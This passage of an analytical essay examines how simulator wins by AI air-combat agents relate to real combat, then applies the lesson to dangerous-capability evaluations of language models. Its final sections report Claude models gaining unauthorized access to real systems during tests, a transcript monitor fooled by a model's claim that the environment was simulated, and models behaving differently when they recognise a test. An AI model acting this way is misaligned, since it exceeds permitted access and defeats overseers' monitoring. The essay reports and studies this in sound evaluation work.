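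The Air Force bought the autonomy software separately. Six companies joined a pool that can compete for work over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won production options, for the stated reason that they could meet "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements". Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) adds that all three had already flown their software.

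The announcement does not mention any wins, in a simulator or in the air. The 2020 results would also have been a poor predictor of the choice. Anduril and Collins were not among the eight AlphaDogfight teams, while Lockheed, the runner-up, got a place in the pool but no production option. Buying Heron may have helped Shield AI succeed, through Heron's engineers and methods as much as its fame, but Shield AI could equally have succeeded because it had working software at the right time.

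The Air Force plans to choose its main software supplier by summer 2027, about a year after it committed to the aircraft. Choosing the aircraft first makes sense if the jet is useful with fairly simple autonomy, as a missile carrier that flies where a pilot tells it to. Software is also much easier to replace than an airframe. But production began before the final selection of the agent that most of these jets will use.

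Under the contract, the Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software provides a combat capability that matches what operators need. This is a better incentive than winning a tournament, if someone measures the capability well.

Production has since sped up. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first Fury built in Ohio had left Anduril's production line by the end of July, and that General Atomics had begun manufacturing its own jet. In October, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it meet what Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*, called "surging" Air Force demand over the next six years.

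### What simulated campaigns contributed

The simulations that influenced the Air Force's thinking about CCAs were simulations of whole wars. The Air Force first imagined Increment 2, the second batch of CCAs, as an expensive, stealthy aircraft. It revisited that idea after wargames suggested that large numbers of simpler drones would be more valuable in a Pacific war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. In March 2026, the Air Force had not yet settled the requirements for Increment 2. Wolfe (2026), in *More Than 20 Companies In The Running For CCA, Increment 2*, reported that nine companies had won initial work on it.

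Outside analysts have also modeled such wars. Asia Times describes a 2025 study by Travis Sharp for the think tank CSBA, in which China invades southwest Taiwan in the mid-2030s. The US Air Force sends 500 CCAs from scattered bases in Japan and the Philippines to patrol around Tainan Airport, up to 1,300 km away, without refueling.

A campaign simulation has to start with an assumption about how well each drone fights. It can't test that assumption. A classic formula for battles of attrition, Lanchester's square law, shows how much depends on it. The law gives a force's fighting strength as

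$$S = qN^2$$

where $N$ is the number of aircraft and $q$ is the effectiveness of each. Suppose the real drones are half as effective as a planner assumed. To keep the same strength, the planner needs $\sqrt{2}$ times as many, or 707 instead of 500. At $25 million to $30 million each, the other 207 would cost between $5 billion and $6 billion.

Real campaign models are far more detailed, but the example suggests why the case for CCAs never needed an agent as good as Falco looked. The formula gives so much weight to the number of drones that drones with mediocre agents can still be worth buying if they are cheap. A failure that affects every drone at once, such as jamming that cuts them off from their pilots, is a much greater threat to the case, because $q$ could then fall close to zero and no affordable number of drones would make up for it.

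### Directive 3000.09

The Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its 2023 version requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot.

The directive also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the system later changes, for instance through machine learning, it needs testing again. AlphaDogfight would have met very little of this standard. Banger had only five short fights in which to adapt, and under the rules there was no radar or data link for him to disrupt.

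Senior officials must also approve some weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. This applies mainly to weapons that can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

The Air Force calls its CCAs semi-autonomous. If it means the word in the directive's sense, the aircraft can skip the senior review but not the testing. But the category depends on what the software is allowed to do, and the Air Force designed the program so that suppliers can update or replace the software quickly. An update that let a jet pick its own targets would move it into the stricter category without any visible change to the aircraft.

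### The operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, does much of the checking. It oversees operational tests independently of the services that want the weapons, and reports to Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, it also evaluates whether autonomous weapons on its oversight list have met the testing standards.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

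The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the authorized civilian positions before and after in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
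| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure, 126 positions with 106 filled, but the same low of 30. Within months, cyber regained four of its five lost positions and space six of its eleven. Air warfare, the area closest to CCAs, regained only two of its ten.

The office also oversees fewer programs, 173 in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. Some of the programs it no longer oversees had ended or merged, so the drop isn't an exact measure of lost oversight. By these figures, the load rose from 3.0 programs per position before the cuts to 5.8 just after them, then fell to 3.8 in January 2026.

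Staff told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The gaps in expertise listed by Breaking Defense include electronic warfare, which may be the most important field for a radio-controlled drone.

### Buying before testing

GAO's warnings concern the whole acquisition system more than CCAs. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) focuses on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for new weapons that skips some of the usual steps. Test office staff feared that the services could use it to avoid operational tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. The assessment has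 no separate entry for CCAs, and the Air Force's contract announcement doesn't state which route they follow.

The law bars major programs from going beyond low-rate production before an initial operational test, but it allows orders for early batches, and testers need those aircraft. However, the Air Force says the contracts begin "full-scale manufacturing", which is hard to reconcile with that limit. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026) mentions a new production line that can build 150 jets a year, roughly the whole number planned for this decade.

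The Air Force replies that it learns through early use. In February 2026 Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commanded the experimental unit that flies CCAs, described its plans without mentioning an initial operational test. General Dale White, who oversees the program, said the omission was deliberate. "I hate to call it flight test," he told reporters in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, preferring the term "operator orientation". Jensen looked forward to learning and trying out ideas "rather than worrying about validation and verification of system requirements".

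In April the unit flew YFQ-44A sorties from Edwards Air Force Base to refine its tactics while development continued, Defence Industry Europe reported. Colonel Alec Spencer, who directs an Air Force office that certifies weapons for aircraft, told the conference covered by Aerospace America that cost, schedule and performance "are no longer the metrics anymore", and that the measure is whether a system solves the operator's problem. The Air Force nonetheless awarded the three software options based on schedule and affordability.

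There are good arguments for early use. According to GAO, major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and an agent designed in 2026 would be badly out of date by 2038. Operators also notice things that engineers miss, as the X-62A's pilots did when an agent closed in too fast. Even the test office wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational tests, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The same report says testers must keep comparing simulation predictions with physical test results.

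Experimental flying and operational testing serve different purposes. Jensen's unit can adapt its tactics to each jet's weaknesses, which is the right way to get the most out of the aircraft. An operational test sets the mission and the standard in advance, and the aircraft can fail it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Armed Services Committee has asked whether the experimental unit duplicates other testing. Replacing that testing would be a more serious problem, because the people learning to make the aircraft work would also be the main judges of whether it does.

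## How large the gap was and how the claims widened

Nobody outside the programs can say how much worse an AI agent fights in a real jet than in a simulator. Measuring this simulation gap requires the same agent's scores in both, and the Air Force keeps its flight scores secret.

Falco won all five of its fights in 2020, and Frank Kendall called the fights he experienced in the X-62A in 2024 "roughly" even. The difference of about 50 percentage points doesn't measure the gap between simulated and real fights, because the agent, the opposing pilot, the safety limits and the way of judging a fight had all changed in between. The 2024 agents may have been better than Falco and done worse only because the rules banned Falco's favorite attack. They may also have faced a better pilot.

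Publishing the secret scores would therefore not be enough to measure the gap. The Air Force would also have to run the same versions of the agents in the simulator, against the same pilots and under the same distance limits. Engineers changed the agents almost daily, so this may no longer be possible for the 2023 flights.

The public record does allow some indirect measures. Each captures part of the problem and can mislead if it stands in for the whole.

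### Months from the simulator to the air

Counting in calendar months from Falco's win in August 2020, the delays were as follows:

| Event | Date | Months after the win |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents first fly the X-62A | December 2022 | 28 |
| The X-62A flies against a crewed F-16 | September 2023 | 37 |
| DARPA announces that an agent has flown a VENOM F-16 | July 2026 | 71 |

Much of this time had little to do with how well the agents flew. Search, the test pilot, describes months of planning and coordination among dozens of organizations before the X-62A flights. A joint team from the Air Force and MIT formed in 2022, trained a new kind of neural network and had it flying live within six months. The jet, its safety system and the approval process already existed or were nearly ready by then, which probably explains most of the difference in time.

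*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that ground testing for two new X-62A programs took less than three months. One was the infrared intercept program, and the other put a third-party agent in the jet to test software rules that keep an agent within limits set by its operators.

So the 28 months mostly measure how long it took to prepare the first aircraft, and the 71 months mostly measure how long it took to convert ordinary ones. Neither figure is the time it took to repeat Falco's result in the air. More than six years after the match, nobody has published a score showing an agent beating a pilot in real jets.

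### What each later test removed

Another way to judge progress is to list the simulator's assumptions and check which ones each test removed. In AlphaDogfight, both aircraft, the data and the weapon were simulated, and only the human pilot, Banger, was real.

| Test | Assumption removed | Assumption kept |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | A simulated aircraft | Virtual enemies and weapons |
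| X-62A, September 2023 | A virtual opponent | The opponent sends its own position |
| Gripen E, June 2025 | Position data sent by the opponent | Nobody fires a missile |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Position data sent by the target, in X-62A tests | No weapons, one known target |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | A special jet that imitates an F-16 | No opponent mentioned |
| Two FQ-44As, October 2026 | A pilot aboard, and a single aircraft | Opponent and weapons unclear |
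| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | A simulated missile launch | A digital target |

The removals are not cumulative from one row to the next. The YFQ-42A, for example, used a virtual target, although the X-62A had flown against a real one three years earlier. A reader of the middle column could easily conclude that agents can now do everything listed there at once.

In 2025, Search listed what the X-62A flights still lacked, including real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. Real sensors have since been added. The other two are harder to add because safety rules require some cooperation. No public account describes an agent fighting a crewed jet that was free to jam and deceive it.

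The table also can't show how much each assumption contributed to the gap. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts that an agent flew on infrared data in April 2026. Repeating them with position data from the target would have required a few more flights, and the difference in success rate would have measured one part of the gap.

### The same agent in another aircraft

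Simulators can at least show how sensitive an agent is to a change in its surroundings. The F-22 result from Sun and Tan's simulator was part of a larger test. They had an agent trained only in the F-16 fly five types of aircraft, once with flight-controller settings made for each aircraft and once with the F-16's settings throughout. Each figure is a win rate over 960 fights against the same scripted opponent:

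| Aircraft | Agent, aircraft's own settings | Agent, F-16 settings | A scripted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 31.9% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% | 3.8% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% | 11.4% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% | 8.8% |

With the F-16's controller settings, the agent won 53% of its fights in the F-16 and none in the F-22. Its win rate differed by 53 percentage points between two simulations, with no real aircraft involved. The agent's tactics were the same, but the controller probably couldn't make the F-22 carry them out.

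More varied training did not fix this. Sun and Tan trained a second agent on all five aircraft, and it won 66% of its fights in the F-16 but only 0.3% in the F-22 with the wrong settings. The first agent did best in the F-22 when it had the right settings, but so did the scripted agent, so the aircraft may account for much of that 80% (see the last column of the table).

Sun and Tan recovered only the totals from an older experiment, not the records of individual fights, and they tested against one fixed opponent. They present the result as evidence about controllers, not about which learning method is better, and say their simulator is not a model of operational combat. Some of the percentages, such as 0.34%, don't match any whole number of wins out of 960, which is another reason not to rely on the decimals, but the drop from 53% to zero is far too large for that to matter.

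The 53-point gap shows that a mismatch unrelated to tactics can wipe out an agent's win rate. It is not a forecast for real jets, because engineers who move an agent to a new aircraft know they have to adapt the controller, and the X-62A avoids much of the problem by imitating the aircraft the agent expects.

### Drone racing, where the skill carried over

Small racing drones are the best evidence that simulator wins can carry over to the real world. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an agent that flies a quadrotor through a series of gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. It learned to fly in a simulator in 50 minutes on a single workstation, before some fine-tuning with real data. It then raced three human champions on a physical track and won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7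 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper.

Swift won 15 of 25 races (60%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 79%. On wins alone, it was roughly level with the champions. Its speed is better evidence of an advantage, because it set the fastest race time by half a second. The humans had practiced on the track for a week, a chance Banger never had in DARPA's simulator.

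A tougher test followed in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organizers supplied the drones, allowed one camera and one motion sensor on each, and banned external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent flew the two-lap course in 16.56 seconds and beat three human world champions in a knockout, where the best human time was 19.14 seconds. The wins were less clear than these times suggest, because none of the three humans recorded a time in the heats they lost to the agent. The agent didn't record a time in the final either, so it presumably won by getting farther.

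Bahnam and colleagues compared the same agents in simulation and in real flight, which nobody has done publicly for air combat. Real completion times closely matched the simulated average. Their most reliable agent finished 88% of 43 real flights, compared with roughly 90% in the simulator. But simulated crash rates generally matched real ones less closely than simulated times did, because the simulator didn't accurately model the errors that the drone's vision system made in estimating its position. So even for one agent on one course, the size of the gap depended on what they measured.

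Several conditions made this possible, and air combat shares only some of them.

Swift had a map of the track in advance, which an enemy pilot would not provide. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the surroundings look different from those in training. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that every gate in Abu Dhabi was an identical square 1.5 m across.

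Swift's designers needed only three real flights, about 50 seconds in total, to record how the real drone and its sensors differed from the simulated ones. They measured the differences with motion-capture cameras, added them to the simulator and trained the agent further. In a simulated comparison, three rival methods all completed the course under ideal conditions, but none finished a single lap once either the physics or the sensor data became realistic.

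Bahnam and colleagues instead varied the simulated drone's properties widely during training, many of them by 40% or 50%, so that the real drone would mostly fall within the range. Random variation doesn't always work, since one of the methods that failed in Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison also relied on it. Both teams could find out what worked by crashing racing drones and repairing them, but a crash in a fighter may kill someone.

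The task was also the same in the simulator and in the hall. A drone wins a race by passing the gates sooner, and no formula has to stand in for a gun or a missile. This removes most of the problem of construct validity, which flight data cannot fix for AlphaDogfight's cone.

Air combat most clearly lacks the last condition. A racer can win without understanding its opponent, and these agents flew courses very well but dealt poorly with other drones. Swift had no information about its opponent, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. The Abu Dhabi agent won three of the four events but came third when four drones raced at once, because it had no way to avoid collisions.

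The X-62A flights fit this pattern. Agents that had learned to fly in simulators could fly a real jet, as one would expect from drone racing. But drone racing provides little evidence about whether they can beat an enemy who is trying to fool them.

### How the claims widened

While testers removed the simulator's assumptions one at a time over six years, some reports removed them all in a headline. The results grew in five ways, and not always at the hands of journalists:

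| Change | Example | Where it entered |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the task | ALPHA's long-range missile fights became dogfights | News reports and headlines |
| Dropping the conditions | Most reports on Falco left out the cone that replaced a gun | News reports |
| Dropping the conditions | Shield AI cited Heron's 5–0 win without mentioning a simulator | Company release |
| Promoting the opponent | Gene Lee, an air battle manager, became a fighter pilot | News reports and headlines |
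| Promoting the opponent | One 5–0 match became a win over "human expert pilots" | Research paper |
| Promoting the opponent | Lee and 12 others became "the world's top pilots" | Company release |
| Changing the purpose | ALPHA, a training opponent, became a future combat pilot | University release, then headlines |
| Reporting a plan or idea as fact | DARPA's tools were "now ready for weapons systems designers" before the final | Official speech |
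| Reporting a plan or idea as fact | A thought experiment about a drone became a simulator test | Official speech |

Reporting a different task from the one tested probably misleads readers most, because it credits the agent with an ability nobody tested. Overstating the opponent's standing does less harm than it might seem, because Banger was an excellent pilot and the match was still a poor guide to combat.

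Dropped conditions are the easiest to repair, since one sentence is often enough and usually already exists somewhere. Dantas and colleagues say near the end of their paper that they ran everything in simulation, that the agents' opponents didn't adapt, and that pilots judged the agents by watching recordings, without a comparison with real flight data. None of this is in their abstract. Some claims therefore widen within a paper, before any press officer or reporter has read it, as they did in the two technical papers on AlphaDogfight.

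Reports of a result also leave out more of its conditions as time passes. The most detailed reports of Falco's win appeared within days, and the least detailed came later, as background to other news. In its July 2026 announcement of the VENOM flight, DARPA wrote that the X-62A had "proved an AI agent could autonomously pilot a fighter jet in a dogfight". That is fair as a description of the flying, but the release didn't mention that the opposing jet had reported its own position.

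Headlines don't always widen the claim. DARPA titled that announcement "DARPA, U.S. Air Force fly AI-controlled F-16", but the headline of Stassis (2026), *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, was more cautious and made clear that the jets had pilots. Headlines about Kendall's flight differed in a similar way. One newspaper wrote that the AI jet came up "trumps", while the headline of Copp (2024), *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, didn't mention a winner.

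### Exaggeration measured in another field

The examples in the table are not a random sample, so they can't show how often each step adds an exaggeration. Nobody seems to have counted this for military AI, but researchers have for health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. It counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper being reported.

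Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work with releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories with an exaggerated claim, depending on whether the press release already had one:

| Kind of claim | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release not exaggerated | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release not exaggerated |
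|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or other non-human studies | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

In 2011, between 33% and 40% of the press releases went beyond their papers, depending on the kind of claim. Combining these rates with the number of stories in each group suggests that roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. The other two links held up well in the replication, but the link for advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect this is because of how exaggerated advice was defined, since a press officer who adds a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate would count as exaggerating.

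In both British samples, exaggerated press releases were not significantly more likely to make the news. But Schat and colleagues, whose study Bratton and colleagues discuss, found that exaggerated releases in a Dutch sample were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

These studies can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories, because reporters may have drawn the same conclusions from the papers themselves. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a randomized trial of 312 press releases, suggesting wording for some of them that matched the strength of the evidence. News headlines then matched the evidence 56% of the time, compared with 52% without the suggestions. The main claims in the stories showed no clear difference. The effect is small, but many releases in the comparison group were already careful, which left little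 to improve. More careful wording didn't reduce coverage, with 55% of releases making the news in both groups.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to air combat, because a university describing a study of wine has different motives from a company selling an AI pilot or an air force trying to impress a rival. Sumner and colleagues' main measure, which tracks whether claims grow stronger, would also miss the omission behind the most common distortion of ALPHA. The university's release didn't say what kind of combat it was, and reporters described the kind they knew.

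Their method also needs a paper to compare the news with, and air combat often lacks one. The first reports on Falco were based on a livestream, before either technical paper on the contest was out. For the 2023 dogfights, there is still nothing anyone could use to check a claim that the AI won.

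## What this means for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities

In *dangerous-capability evaluations*, AI companies and government institutes test new models for abilities that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a virus. Most of these tests take place in some kind of simulator, such as a practice network, a set of exam questions or a software project that a program grades. Like anyone who read about Falco's 5–0 win, evaluators have a score and need to know what it means outside the test.

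### From a score to harm

Inferring that someone could use a model to cause harm because it passed a test requires at least five assumptions, about the task, the information, the opponent, the tools and the supervision.

| Assumption | In AlphaDogfight | In a typical written biology test |
|---|---|---|
| The task includes the hard parts of the real one | A cone replaced the gun | Nobody has to handle living cells |
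| The information is no better than in reality | The simulator supplied exact positions | The question contains the relevant facts |
| The opponent is as capable as a real one | One pilot, with nothing to jam | No police and no suspicious suppliers |
| The tools are the ones people would really use | The simulator where Falco had trained | Often the model alone, without other software |
| The supervision is the same | Nobody could interrupt the agent | Testers may switch off the safety filters |

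These assumptions can also fail in ways that make a test understate the danger. For example, criminals may have more time than the testers had, or better software to use with the model.

Evaluators seldom estimate numerically how much harm a test score implies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* is an exception. Its forecasters considered a future trial in which a language model made novices five times as successful at laboratory work, and associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They presumably expected harm to grow more slowly than skill because an attacker needs more than skill. The factor of two is a guess, but it is easier to dispute than a vague description such as "concerning".

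### How a certain win becomes 66%

Here is an invented example. An agent wins every fight in a simulator. To win a real fight, it must also find the enemy with its own sensors, keep its radio link, cope with an unfamiliar tactic and fire a missile that works. Each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a real win is

$$1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

Every condition was likely to hold, and yet a certain win has become a two-in-three chance. With ten such conditions it would be 35%.

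The result depends on the four conditions failing independently. The agent would win 90% of its real fights if they always failed together, and 60% if no two ever did. Jamming can spoil the radar and the radio at once, so some failures will probably coincide. But an enemy also looks for the weakest condition and tries to make it fail, which would lower the 90% itself.

The calculation covers a single attempt. A fighter may get only one, while someone attacking computers can often try again at little cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

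$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack tool that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. It could therefore be very dangerous, even though a weapon with the same success rate would be nearly useless.

### Why the errors differ in cost

Suppose an air force gains $G$ if a new weapon works in battle and loses $L$ if it fails. Fielding the weapon makes sense only if $pG > (1-p)L$, or

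$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the weapon has to work more than 90% of the time to be worth using, so the agent with a 66% chance of success isn't ready.

Now suppose that the agent belongs to someone else, and that a safeguard costing $C$ would prevent a harm of size $H$. The safeguard is worth buying if

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the burden of the safeguard, any probability above 1% justifies the safeguard. A probability of 66% is far above that threshold, though it is too low to justify fielding the weapon.

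A skeptic who points out that a simulator omits four conditions also needs evidence that those conditions are hard to meet. If the four are equally likely, each must hold less than 32% of the time to reduce a win that is certain in simulation to a 1% chance in the real world.

Preparation can also do harm. Safety filters can block legitimate science, and a false alarm about a rival's weapon can speed up an arms race. Shield AI, for example, cited an unexplained Chinese claim as a reason to deploy American agents faster. A simulator win is a better reason to take cheap or reversible steps, such as a harder test or work on a safeguard, than to rush a weapon into service.

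A system's failure on a capability test is also weak evidence of safety because the result goes out of date. In nine months, the dogfighting agents went from barely flying to beating an experienced pilot.

Language models have improved quickly too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By March the estimate for the best model was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. In November,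 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

A January finding that models usually failed ten-hour tasks could have been correct and still been a poor guide to what models could do that summer. Evaluators should therefore report negative results with a date after which they should no longer be relied on.

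### Computer security: when the test is the real thing

Tests of computer attacks avoid much of the gap between simulation and reality that makes air combat results hard to interpret. A flight simulator only approximates real flight, but a practice computer can run exactly the same software as the real target. An attack that works on the practice computer should therefore work on any machine with the same software and settings.

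In 2026, some tests that were meant to be simulations accidentally involved real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The evaluators thought they were running a simulation while the models were attacking real systems. This differs from the 2023 drone story, in which the press reported a simulation that had never happened.

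This evidence of ability is hard to dismiss as an artifact of the test. It doesn't show that the models could break into any system, because some real targets are much better defended than others. The tests also ran without the safeguards that protect released models. Anthropic reports that its newer live monitors reliably catch this behavior, and that the security filters on one released model would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. With those safeguards in place, models with the same ability would have done much less damage.

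In the most serious incident, a different monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. An evaluation that says only that a monitor was watching therefore describes the supervision too vaguely.

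The incidents also showed what a model would do, as distinct from what it can do. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misbehavior this severe. The company had never tested a model on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It later built simulated versions, and in one of them Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models.

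Those percentages are much less reliable than they look. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably too high. And whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly treated some part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. Falco's behavior did not depend on recognizing that it was in a simulator, but a language model may act differently if it recognizes a test. It could behave worse because nobody can get hurt, or better because somebody is grading it, and running the same scenario more times would not show which.

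A more ordinary dispute about a hacking score concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organizations. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding flaws in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two abilities that the public argument had mixed together.

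Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of how well the model builds attacks and estimated that it was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 organizations rose to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic's program had also provided up to $100 million of computing credits, so much of the rise may have come from more intensive searching. In curl, a heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

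Epoch AI also found reasons the model could look less impressive than it was. On several tests, the model and a rival both scored close to the maximum, so the tests couldn't show how far apart they were. Some comparisons used an early version of the model that was close to its rival. Both sides of the argument could cite true results because they were partly talking about different versions of the model.

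Much of this evidence still came from tests without an opponent. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as the reporter Tom Quinn noted. Testing on the same software that real targets run avoids the kind of error that simulated physics introduces, but it doesn't account for people who notice an attack and respond.

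### Biology: good answers and difficult laboratory work

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Those questions did not measure whether it could help a beginner do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomized trial in a real laboratory.

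Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that modeled parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

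Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The exam score had been a poor predictor of how much the model would help in the laboratory. Models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task, and a beginner may not recognize such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how to do something with your hands.

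This result is also easy to overstate. So few people finished that the AI group's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks. They had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but both groups did far worse than expected.

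The results for partial progress were slightly different. The group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, language models raised success at a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. I read "no significant difference" as modest help, perhaps none, and probably no large jump.

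The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The organizers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, which a real attacker could not count on. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They also tested beginners, and teams of experts might gain more or less from the same models.

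One of the organizers reports in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million, which is affordable, but that preparing it took four people more than a year and the leading companies released four new models while it was running. The post proposes a large trial about every six months to check the faster written tests, at least for models whose release a company can still reverse or restrict. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because building them takes months.

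### Software: code that passes and code that people accept

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the projects' own automated tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers read 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to use. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation, even when the central code worked.

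Only four of those 15 had passed the automated tests. None of the four was acceptable, but with so few submissions, the true share that are acceptable could still be as high as 53%. A larger METR study the next year gave a better estimate. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI (METR, 2026). They would have rejected about half of those that passed automated grading, according to The Decoder.

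The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Without this comparison, readers would blame the AI for every rejection, including some that human-written code would also have received. AlphaDogfight would have been much more informative with a similar comparison, such as a second human pilot flying against Banger under the same rules.

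Part of this gap doesn't matter when testing for dangerous capabilities. A maintainer may reject code because it is hard to read or lacks documentation, but an attacker who needs it to work once probably doesn't care. A score that overstates a model's usefulness to a software company can therefore be about right for an attacker.

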